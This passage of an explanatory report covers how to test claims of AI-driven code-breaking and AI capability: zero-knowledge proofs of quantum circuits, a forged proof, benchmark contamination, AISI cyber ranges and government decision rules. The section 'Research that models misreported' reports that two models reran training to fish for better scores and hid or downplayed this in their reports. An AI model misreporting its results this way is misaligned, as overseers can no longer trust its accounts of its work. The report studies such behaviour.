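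A commitment does not show that the text is true. Hoskinson's hash proved only that he knew a title. Aaronson at first described him as one of many cryptographers briefed on the work, but the later version of the post, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), describes him only as a cryptocurrency executive. Commitments are also easy to abuse. Someone could post a hundred hashes from different accounts, each for a different cipher, and reveal only the one that turned out to be right.

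### Keys chosen by an outsider

A laboratory that can recover private keys can demonstrate this without revealing its method. A government agency generates fresh key pairs and gives the laboratory only the public keys. The laboratory recovers the private keys and uses them to sign messages the agency chooses. The agency can check the signatures in moments. This works like a public challenge number, except that nobody else has to know the test took place.

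The agency has to choose keys that are too large for published attacks to break but small enough for the claimed attack. On a 112-bit elliptic curve, the best published attack takes about 2^56 steps. A laboratory with a thousand chips, each performing a billion steps a second, could finish in less than a day, so success wouldn't show that it had a new method. On a 160-bit curve, the published attack needs about 2^80 steps, which would take the same chips nearly 40,000 years. If the rumoured attack on 256-bit curves is real and its exponent scales down in proportion, it would need about 2^53 steps at 160 bits, which a hundred such chips could finish in about a day.

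A correct answer within a week would be hard to explain unless the laboratory had a better attack or someone had leaked the key. Repeating the test at several key sizes would show how fast the required computation grows. Each key should be on a different curve, because an attacker can reuse work across keys on the same curve.

The test sets only a lower limit on what the laboratory can do, since the laboratory could answer slowly to hide the strength of its attack. It also works only for attacks that someone can run, at least on smaller keys. Anthropic's lattice attack couldn't pass it, because the attack needs a quantum computer that doesn't exist.

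### Convincing a colour-blind friend

A zero-knowledge proof can help show that an attack would work without revealing it, even if nobody can run the attack yet. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend thinks they are identical. Your friend puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You say whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you would be right half the time by luck. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million, so after twenty correct answers your friend is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

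The game depends on your friend choosing unpredictably. If you could see his hands in a mirror, you would get every answer right even with identical balls.

Researchers worked out the idea of zero-knowledge proofs in the mid-1980s. Any proof that someone can verify can be turned into a zero-knowledge proof, as Bischoff explains in *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*. In modern versions, the prover usually runs a public computer program on a secret input, and software turns a record of every step into a short file that anyone can check. If the program adds two secret numbers and gets 5, a checker can use the file to confirm that the answer is right without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

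### Google's hidden circuits

In March 2026 Google used this technique to support a claim about quantum computers. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) announced a way to run Shor's algorithm with fewer computing resources against secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that protects Bitcoin and Ethereum. One version needed at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected qubit built from hundreds of physical ones, and Toffoli gates are the operations that take up most of the running time. They withheld the circuit, the list of operations the quantum computer would perform.

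The zero-knowledge proof covered only one part of the attack, a circuit that adds two points on the curve. Google proved that it had a circuit matching a published hash. It also proved that this circuit used at most 1,425 logical qubits, 17 million operations and an average of 2.1 million Toffoli gates, and that it added points correctly on 9,024 test inputs. Google proved a similar statement about a second circuit with fewer qubits and more gates. An ordinary computer could run the tests because the circuits used only operations that are easy to simulate.

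Google's program derived the test inputs from the circuit itself, using a hash function, because no outsider was there to choose them. Any change to the circuit would have changed the tests, so Google couldn't tailor one to the other. A circuit that gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs would have had less than one chance in 2^130 of passing. Shor's algorithm tolerates errors on 1% of inputs, so the circuit didn't have to be perfect.

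Readers can work out from there how many gates the full attack needs. It performs 28 additions, each with table lookups that take another 196,608 gates. That makes 28 × (2,100,000 + 196,608), or about 64 million gates, which is within the 70 million Google announced. But the proof doesn't cover Google's estimate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could recover a key in about nine minutes, which depends on assumptions about hardware.

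The proof also had a flaw. In April the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof that Google's original checking software accepted. The company's *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes two bugs in the program that tested the circuits. When the company labelled an operation with an invalid code number, the program performed the operation but didn't count it. The program also didn't check that an operation's inputs and output were different qubits, so a circuit could erase information in a way that quantum computing doesn't allow.

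The forged proof was for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, although the real count was about 6 million. Zero is obviously absurd, but a fraudster would have claimed something like 1.9 million, and nothing in the proof would have revealed the lie. Google fixed the bugs, and Babbush and colleagues revised their paper on 15 April. Their claims stood because their own circuits hadn't exploited the bugs.

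Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published the testing program. It concluded that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to software rather than eliminating it. An official who receives such a proof should therefore ask who has tried to forge one.

Google's proof has another weakness, which has mattered more since December. Its final step relies on pairing-based elliptic curves, which were on the NSA's list, and a large quantum computer could forge the proof. A lab that wants to prove it has a secret attack on elliptic curves would do better to use a proof system that doesn't depend on them.

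### Sixty-three days

Craig Gidney, who had found the improvement about a year before, wanted to publish it openly. The zero-knowledge proof was a compromise with people who thought that unwise. He writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) that the team didn't expect the secret to last the year. The most demanding part of adding points is a multiplication. A few months earlier, in a paper about a different quantum algorithm, the team had explained how to multiply using fewer qubits, so anyone who read both papers could combine them.

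André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, did so. His *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) came out on 1 June, 63 days after Google submitted its paper, though Bischoff writes that the secret lasted only a few days. He split Euclid's method for finding common factors into two circuits, one that runs the method and records each step, and another that replays the record to get the result.

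A public contest then improved on both designs. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report in *ECDSA.Fail* that more than a hundred people and their AI agents competed for the lowest score, calculated as the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July the best score was less than half that of Google's low-gate circuit. The contest task was slightly easier than Google's, so the researchers also adapted the winning circuit for the full attack. This makes the comparison fairer, though they caution that the two groups count resources differently.

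| Circuit for adding two points | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | Secret |
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | Secret |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Published |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Published |
| Contest circuit, adapted for the full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Published |

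The figures for Schrottenloher's circuits come from PostQuantum's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). His results, which anyone could inspect, confirmed Google's claim more convincingly than the zero-knowledge proof had.

### Proving which model gave an answer

Claims about AI also raise the question of whether the model named in the announcement produced the result. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way to prove that it did without revealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The company that runs the model first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model. For each response, it then produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model computed that response. A customer could use these proofs to catch a company that secretly substituted a cheaper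 model.

Anthropic tested its system, FlashProve, on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model released by Meta. According to 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), each proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. But producing the proof takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as producing the response. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) also gives this figure. At that rate, proving half an hour of a model's output would take the same hardware between 35 and 48 hours. That would be too much computation for everyday use, but feasible for a single discovery that might change government policy.

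The system is a research prototype, and it works only if the company running the model cooperates. A valid proof doesn't show that the response is correct, or how many failed attempts came before it. It doesn't show that the model came up with the main idea either, since a person could have put it in the prompt. To judge what Claude contributed to factoring RSA-896, for example, an outsider would also need to see what Weis typed.

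### Sealed review and the DES S-boxes

When a method is too sensitive to publish and too complicated to prove in zero knowledge, the finder can show it in full to a few experts who have agreed to keep it secret, and the experts can publish a verdict. The finder should also add random data to the document and publish a hash of the result, so that outsiders can later confirm the experts reviewed the same text.

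Outsiders can infer only what the verdict covers. Britain's NCSC called the December discovery new and valid, but it did not confirm what an attack would cost. A panel could assess that cost too without describing the method.

Even a clear verdict from a panel may not settle whether an attack is sound. If a panel would endorse a sound attack 95% of the time and an unsound one 5% of the time, its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 19, which turns prior odds of 1 to 20 that the attack is sound into roughly even odds. Having five members sign adds little to that evidence if they reached their conclusion together, so each should write down a verdict before hearing the others.

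Outsiders may also have to wait a long time to find out whether the experts were right. IBM designed DES, the cipher that AES replaced, in the early 1970s with advice from the NSA. DES scrambles data using eight tables called S-boxes, and the designers would not fully explain how they had chosen them. Critics suspected a hidden weakness. In 1978, after an investigation, a US Senate committee reported that the NSA had certified DES as free of any mathematical weakness it knew of, but the public could not check this.

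In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, an attack that encrypts pairs of messages with a chosen difference and tracks how the difference spreads. It worked well against several other ciphers, but DES was unusually resistant, and even small changes to its S-boxes made it much weaker. This suggested that the designers of DES had known about the attack. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, confirmed in 1994 that IBM had known about it by 1974 and kept it secret after talking to the NSA.

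The S-boxes had therefore made DES stronger, and the critics were wrong to suspect them. But the critics were right that DES's 56-bit key was too short, which anyone could judge without secret information. In 1998 a machine that cost less than $250,000 found a DES key in 56 hours. The NSA's assurance was also limited to attacks it knew about. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, a different attack that the S-boxes resisted less well.

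### What secrecy buys

IBM's secret lasted about sixteen years and Google's about two months. Few people outside intelligence agencies studied ciphers in 1974, and IBM never announced that it had found anything. Google told a large audience exactly how well its circuits performed, and that audience had AI agents to help uncover the secret. IBM's silence also did harm, because other designers didn't know what to guard against. The Japanese company NTT published a cipher called FEAL in 1987, and differential cryptanalysis broke its early versions easily.

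Babbush and colleagues defend withholding attack details by comparing them to software flaws, which researchers routinely keep quiet until the maker has had time to fix them. Replacing elliptic curves takes much longer than fixing a program, so they think a longer silence is justified. But they want to publish an estimate of the computing resources an attack would need, because people who overestimate them may put off changing their systems. They think the estimate needs a proof because an unsupported one could frighten investors and damage a currency even if it was wrong. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, urge other research teams to follow their example.

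Some people expect much more secrecy. According to realmscape's *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits “private”*, Justin Drake, a co-author of Google's paper, told people to assume from now on that "state-of-the-art algorithms will be censored". He later co-wrote the paper on the contest that published better circuits than Google's.

Gidney now thinks researchers should publish openly, for three reasons. Announcing a secret draws attention to the problem, and quantum computing is such a small field that the number of people working on it could easily rise a hundredfold. Just knowing that a solution exists can help someone find it. And publishing a zero-knowledge proof shows violent people whom to threaten for the method.

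His second reason applies to any announcement, with or without a proof. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that a better attack exists is unlikely to spend a year looking for it, but a credible announcement raises that estimate to nearly 100%. Published details also make the search easier. Trail of Bits worked out from Google's qubit count that the hidden circuit must have avoided using about 512 extra qubits that one standard approach requires, so anyone trying to reproduce it knew what problem to solve. The NSA's guidance in December similarly led outsiders to suspect 256-bit curves, and anyone with a capable AI model can now search for an attack on them.

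Open publication looks like the better choice for Google's result. Nobody had a quantum computer that could run the circuits, so attackers couldn't have used them during the 63 days, while defenders could have checked the designs. The case for secrecy is stronger when an attack runs on ordinary computers. Even two months would let large companies change their websites and browsers, though not every passport, car and payment terminal. A laboratory that announces such an attack should expect others to find it within months, and should agree with the companies most at risk on what they can replace before then.

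## Independent tests of what an AI model can do

How soon rivals will find a secret attack depends on what their AI models can do, which is much harder to check than a pair of prime factors. Multiplying the factors of RSA-896 gives the same answer every time, but a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. A reported success may overstate the model's ability if it saw the answer during training, a person supplied the main idea, or the company left out the failed attempts. Testers may also underestimate a model if they try too few times or give it poor tools.

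### How 2% becomes a near-certainty

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 2% of attempts. In 200 attempts, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^200). A company that published only the success would be telling the truth but would badly mislead readers about what the model can do. An outsider who then made ten attempts would have an 82% chance of seeing no successes, and might wrongly accuse the company of lying.

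A 2% success rate matters most when successes are easy to recognise and attempts are cheap. Someone trying to break into a network knows at once when an attempt has worked. The Decoder gives prices for a long hacking test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. One attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but only $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so 200 attempts would cost about $17,000 with Claude or $238 with DeepSeek. The same success rate would be much less useful to a mathematician who had to read 200 proofs to find the four good ones.

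The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. But a 2% average could also mean that the model always solves one problem in 50 and never solves the others, in which case more attempts would not help. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to try many problems and repeat each one several times.

Small numbers of runs also make progress hard to measure. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an AISI test called The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for an earlier version. Two versions that each succeeded 45% of the time would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version also completed a second test in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no model had passed that test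 before.

### Elicitation and contamination

Passing a test shows that a model can do at least that much, but failing one doesn't set an upper limit on its abilities. The model may have failed because the instructions were unclear, the tools were awkward or the computing budget ran out. AISI has warned that its tests may slightly understate what open-weight models (those anyone can download) can do, because nobody tuned those models for the tests.

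Contamination can inflate a model's score. It happens when the training data contains the test questions, or material that gives away the answers, so the model can answer from memory. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software flaws. On a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, the score was 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Contamination could explain the difference, since people publish detailed accounts of old flaws, but the newer flaws may also be harder. Comparing the model's scores on flaws of similar difficulty from just before and just after its training data ends would help separate the two explanations.

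Mistakes in an answer key can reveal contamination. Clark (2026) notes in *Automating AI Research* that about 6% of the labels in one set of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, are wrong or ambiguous. A model that identified every picture correctly might score only about 94%, so a model that scored 99% would have to match many of the faulty labels.

### Two scores that shrank

Reflection 70B raised this suspicion in September 2024 with a score of 99.2% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Matt Shumer, who ran the start-up HyperWrite, announced it as the world's best open-source model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had learned to notice and correct its own mistakes. A researcher at another company soon pointed out that more than 1% of the answers in GSM8K's answer key were probably wrong.

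Anyone could download the model and test it. Within days the testing company Artificial Analysis found that it did worse than the ordinary Llama 3.1 of the same size on a standard test of general knowledge. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave some testers access to a private version, which did better. But testers couldn't see which model was answering them, and some users found signs that the private version was passing their questions to Claude. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, denied this. In October he published a review that attributed some of the original scores to a bug in the testing code and gave a corrected GSM8K score of about 95%.

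OpenAI's o3 also scored lower when outsiders tested it. In December 2024 the company announced that o3 had scored more than 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark on which no earlier model had reached 2%. Epoch AI, the research group that created the benchmark, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%.

OpenAI had tested an earlier version of o3 and let it use a lot of computing time on each problem. Epoch tested the public version, which OpenAI had tuned for speed and everyday use. Epoch thought OpenAI might also have used better supporting software, or an older set of 180 problems instead of the 290 Epoch used. The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers, and even if all 29 were among the older 180, the score on those would be only 16%.

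OpenAI's December chart had included a lower score, close to Epoch's, for o3 with less computing time, so the company had not hidden the difference, but most people remembered only the 25%. Epoch did not disclose until OpenAI announced o3 that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and could see most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known. OpenAI had promised not to train on this material, and no evidence has emerged that it did, but outsiders had no way to check.

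Later models have far exceeded the disputed 25% score, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest group of problems. Concluding in April 2025 that AI was bad at hard mathematics soon proved a bigger mistake than believing the original score.

### Ten problems that people had already solved

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven others. Weil deleted the post after Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, called it a dramatic misrepresentation. Bloom's site listed a problem as open if he personally didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had solved the problems, sometimes many years earlier.

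Finding a forgotten proof is useful, especially if its author used different terms from those a mathematician would search for today. But it is evidence that a model can search the literature, not that it can prove something new. An email to Bloom before the announcement would probably have prevented the mistake. For less famous problems, there may be no such person to ask, and an old solution may go unnoticed for longer.

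Models have since done what Weil claimed. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 settled an Erdős problem that really was open, and Bloom was one of the mathematicians who checked it. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that AI agents are solving several decades-old Erdős problems a month.

### A network with no planted way in

AISI's hacking tests are harder to pass by remembering an answer. Its cyber ranges are simulated company networks that a model must break into without human help. AISI acknowledged that its earlier ranges lacked many defences of real networks, such as people watching for intruders and penalties for setting off alarms. Their builders had also planted a chain of weaknesses for the model to find. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range of this type.

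AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The range had stronger security controls, and the builders did not deliberately include a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run.

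| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and cost about $50, and its typical run took nearly three times as long. Many headlines gave the five-hour figure as its time. Some reports also compared the five hours with the five months it took to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares building a test with passing it, and leaves open how long human attackers would have needed.

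Twelve successes in twelve runs against one network are strong evidence that the model is reliable there. A model with a 78% chance of success in each run would succeed in all twelve only about 5% of the time. The runs don't show how often the model would succeed against other networks.

Several test conditions made the task easier. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to stop the models from helping with hacking, so the results don't apply to the public versions with their safeguards on. Nobody was watching the network for intruders. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no passwords. In effect, the models started like an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. AISI plans to test separately whether they can break in from outside.

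Other conditions may have made the test harder. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up new techniques. The network had no cloud services or real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to search through. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". It also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed, might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different instructions.

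AISI concluded that its test results also supported OpenAI's November rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach this level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. A company has some reason to exaggerate what its models can do, but this rating also had a downside for OpenAI, which limited the more permissive version to approved security users.

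Another outside tester, Irregular, reported more limited success. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model consistently discovered and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two testers may both be right, since "hardened" has no agreed meaning and AISI's models began with extra access. Irregular also tested how well models avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra did so in 52% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51%, so the newer model was barely better at hiding even though it was much better at breaking in. AISI's range had no defenders watching for intruders, so a bank with a good security team might resist an attack better than the range did.

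The institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that the abilities that matter for AI research are also "getting harder to measure". When every new model passes a test, the results no longer show which model is better or by how much.

### Research that models misreported

Some results are hard to judge even after a model has produced them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as SDPO, which human researchers had recently published and which trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and neither had seen the SDPO paper.

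Sol did better. On a generous reading, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared results after similar amounts of time and excluded improvements the rules didn't allow, the figure dropped to 15%. Even that seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

Both models reported better results than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. If random variation gives the scores a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the new method does nothing. The models' records show that they knew this would inflate their results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned them only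 in passing, and Sol's report omitted its own. An official who receives an AI system's account of its own discovery should ask for the full record of runs, as with any other claimant.

Newer models then came out that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it, and it searched the provided code for the method's name. Epoch could no longer use the task to test whether these models could invent something, only whether they could carry out a known idea. The models did not fully match the human result.

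Epoch answered the question in its title with "not yet". That is fair for the task it set, but it tested only one invention, SDPO, which was a demanding choice. SDPO was a published success, and many human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would also have produced nothing worth publishing. A fairer comparison would include the human projects that failed.

Other tests support Epoch's conclusion that high scores don't transfer easily to open-ended work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its overall index of AI capabilities. A likely reason, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, is that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

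### The CRISPR-like discovery

Sometimes people agree that a result is real but dispute who produced it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. The new system's function was still unknown as of early October, according to *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026).

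The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) covers the doubts of Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, about a discovery attributed to Claude. He said it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude, which suggested that Claude might have learned of the finding from its users. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

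The match is weak evidence of copying, since two groups that search the same DNA databases for relatives of CRISPR may well find the same one. How much people contributed is harder to settle. If biologists told the agents which viruses to examine and what pattern to look for, the biologists did much of the work. People may also have contributed after the search, since 950 agents could produce many candidates and choosing the interesting one takes expertise. To judge this, an outsider would need the instructions people gave, any advice they offered during the 21 hours, and a list of the candidates they rejected.

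Anthropic has described human help more clearly in other work. It gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from a chemistry laboratory and a two-sentence prompt, which left little room for expert guidance. In about 20 minutes the model calculated that a compound was 96.4% pure, close to the laboratory's figure of 96.33%.

An outside laboratory can check whether an AI model's design works, but not how much the model contributed to it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two independent firms made and tested proteins that Claude designed to attach to chosen targets. Their tests are good evidence that the designs work, even for someone who doesn't trust Anthropic. But the models started from a long prompt, and testing the proteins can't show how much of the design came from that prompt.

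How much guidance Claude needed matters for policy because it affects who could repeat the search. Thousands of people could do so if a general instruction was enough, but far fewer could if Claude needed experienced biologists to guide it. An official assessing a claim that AI can help to design a pathogen or attack a cipher would also need to ask how much expert guidance the AI needed.

### What a credible report states

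A report on what a model can do should include enough detail for someone else to repeat the test, or at least to see why a second test might give a different result.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and date, and whether outsiders can use it |
| Tools and limits | Supporting software, internet access, and the time and computing allowed per attempt |
| Attempts | How many the testers planned and made, and how they chose the result they report |
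| Earlier exposure | When the problems or answers became public, and when the model's training data ends |
| Human help | All instructions and hints, and who selected the result from the model's output |
| Safeguards | Which ones were on, and whether the test included defenders |
| Cost | The typical cost of an attempt and the total, including failures |
| Failures | Unsolved problems, abandoned runs and mistakes in the set-up |
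| Payment and control | Who paid, who chose the problems, who saw the answers, and who could block publication |

Testers can make the report more convincing by publishing the number of attempts and the standard for success before they begin. If the plan is sensitive, they can publish a hash of it instead. Readers will then notice if the testers stop at the first lucky success or lower the standard afterwards.

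When a company reports a success, an official should first check how many attempts the model made, whether it had seen the task before and how much human help it had, because any of these could make it look more capable than it is. When a tester reports a failure, the official should first check the model's tools, computing budget and safeguards. An attacker who can make 200 attempts may succeed with a model that failed ten times on a small computing budget.

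## How strong the evidence must be before governments act

How much evidence a government needs depends on what it proposes to do. NIST began to retire the hash function SHA-1 eleven years before anyone published a collision, when the known attack was still too expensive for anyone to run. That attack was enough to justify replacing SHA-1 gradually, but not to justify immediately shutting down every website that relied on it.

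### Weighing the cost of acting

A government should act when:

**probability that the claim is true × loss that acting would prevent > cost of acting**

Acting on a claim is worthwhile if the probability that it is true exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. For example, a measure that costs $1 million and would prevent a $100 million loss is worth taking if the claim has more than a 1% chance of being true.

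The figures in the table are invented. They describe a medium-sized country whose government hears that a laboratory can break a cipher the country's banks and ministries use. Each row shows only what that response adds to the ones above it.

| Response | Cost | Loss prevented if the claim is true | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List where the cipher is used | $2 million | $400 million | 0.5% |
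| Speed up its replacement | $300 million | $3 billion | 10% |
| Shut down services that rely on it | $8 billion | $10 billion | 80% |

In the earlier example, the official was left with a probability of about 1% after three newspaper reports repeated one anonymous post. Making the list would cost $2 million and prevent an expected loss of $4 million, so the official should start on it. Faster replacement would cost $300 million and prevent an expected loss of $30 million, so it should wait. If the three reports prove to be independent, the probability rises to 50%, and faster replacement is worth five times its cost. A shutdown still isn't worthwhile, because it would cost $8 billion and prevent an expected loss of $5 billion.

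To use the rule, the official only needs to judge whether the claim's probability is above 0.5%, 10% or 80%. A rough estimate of losses is also enough for the list. If the list would prevent only half as much loss as the table assumes, the probability needed rises to 1%, which is still low. But if a shutdown would prevent only half as much as assumed, it would cost more than it saved even if the claim were true, so no evidence could justify it.

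The three responses also depend on different versions of the claim. A list is useful even if the attack is years from being practical. A shutdown prevents a loss only if someone hostile already has the attack, or soon will, and can afford to use it. Suppose the laboratory factors a challenge number and the official becomes 91% sure that the laboratory has a new method. If there is a 5% chance that criminals or a foreign state have the method too, the probability that matters for the shutdown is under 5%.

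Likewise, after the American and British confirmations of December 2026, an official could be almost sure of the discovery but have no reason to shut anything down, because neither government saw an immediate, widespread threat.

False alarms do harm that the table leaves out. A list made for one rumour can be reused for the next, but each needless shutdown costs billions again and makes people less likely to obey the next order.

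### What a week of review is worth

The official can also wait for more evidence before deciding. Suppose the official thinks the claim has a 20% chance of being true and expects specialists to settle it within a week. Committing the $300 million to faster replacement now has an expected net benefit of $300 million (20% of $3 billion, minus the cost). An official who waits spends the money only if the claim is true. If the week's delay would then add $50 million to the losses, the net benefit of acting on a true claim falls to $2.65 billion ($3 billion minus the $300 million cost and the $50 million in added losses). Waiting is therefore much better, with an expected net benefit of 20% of that amount, or $530 million.

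The answer changes if the government can stop partway. Spread evenly over a year, $300 million is about $6 million a week. Starting now and stopping if the claim fails wastes an expected $5 million or so, while waiting adds an expected $10 million to the losses, so starting now is better. A government that is unsure can therefore often do well by choosing measures it can halt.

Waiting helps only if someone is likely to learn something in the meantime. Eight days were enough to settle the claim about Chen's lattice algorithm, and a government that had dropped its plans for lattice cryptography on the first day would have gained nothing. In December 2026 the laboratories were withholding their methods, so outsiders could not expect to learn much about the weakness by waiting another week.

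Some measures are easy to reverse in principle but hard in practice. A bank that shuts down its payment system can switch it back on, but that doesn't undo the harm to people whose wages didn't arrive. A government that keeps an attack secret can still publish it later, but it can't undo publication. Delay can also do irreversible damage, because nobody can take back an encrypted message that an adversary has already recorded.

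### Mosca's inequality

Recorded messages are the reason to start replacing some ciphers long before anyone can break them. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, a note based on a conference talk, considered how early that has to be. The test now known as Mosca's inequality uses three lengths of time. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it will take to replace the cipher, and *z* the number of years until someone can break it. There is already a problem if

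***x* + *y* > *z***

If a foreign ministry's cables must stay secret for 25 years, replacing the cipher takes five years, and a working attack is 15 years away, then *x* + *y* is 30, which is 15 more than *z*. A cable sent just before the replacement is finished in 2031 should stay secret until 2056, but an adversary who recorded it could read it in 2041. A shop that needs to protect card numbers for three years has a total of only eight years, which leaves seven to spare.

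Mosca was writing about quantum computers, but the inequality works for any attack. A discovery by an AI model can shorten *z*. If *z* fell from 15 years to six, the shop would be two years late, and it could make up those two years by replacing the cipher in three years instead of five. Governments and companies have the most control over *y*, so it makes sense that the official advice in December was about speed.

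For most signatures *x* is close to zero, since a forger can't use a key before breaking it. But *y* can be very long. If a country needs ten years to replace its passports and an attack is six years away, forgers will have four years to use the attack.

Nobody knows *z*, so the official has to estimate the probability that an attack will arrive within *x* + *y* years and use that probability in the decision rule. The estimate hardly matters for the NSA, which has secrets to keep for 75 years and would be too late even if the attack arrived in 2090. It already had good reason to want a fast migration before any AI laboratory reported a discovery. New evidence matters much more to the shop, because its best course depends on whether *z* is six years or 15.

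### The argument over evidence-based policy

There is a wider argument in AI policy about how much proof governments should require before they act. The second International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, calls the problem an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may impose measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, and one that waits for stronger evidence may leave people unprotected. The experts make no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes.

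Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in 2024 that evidence of AI's risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy". California Governor Gavin Newsom similarly said that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, that year.

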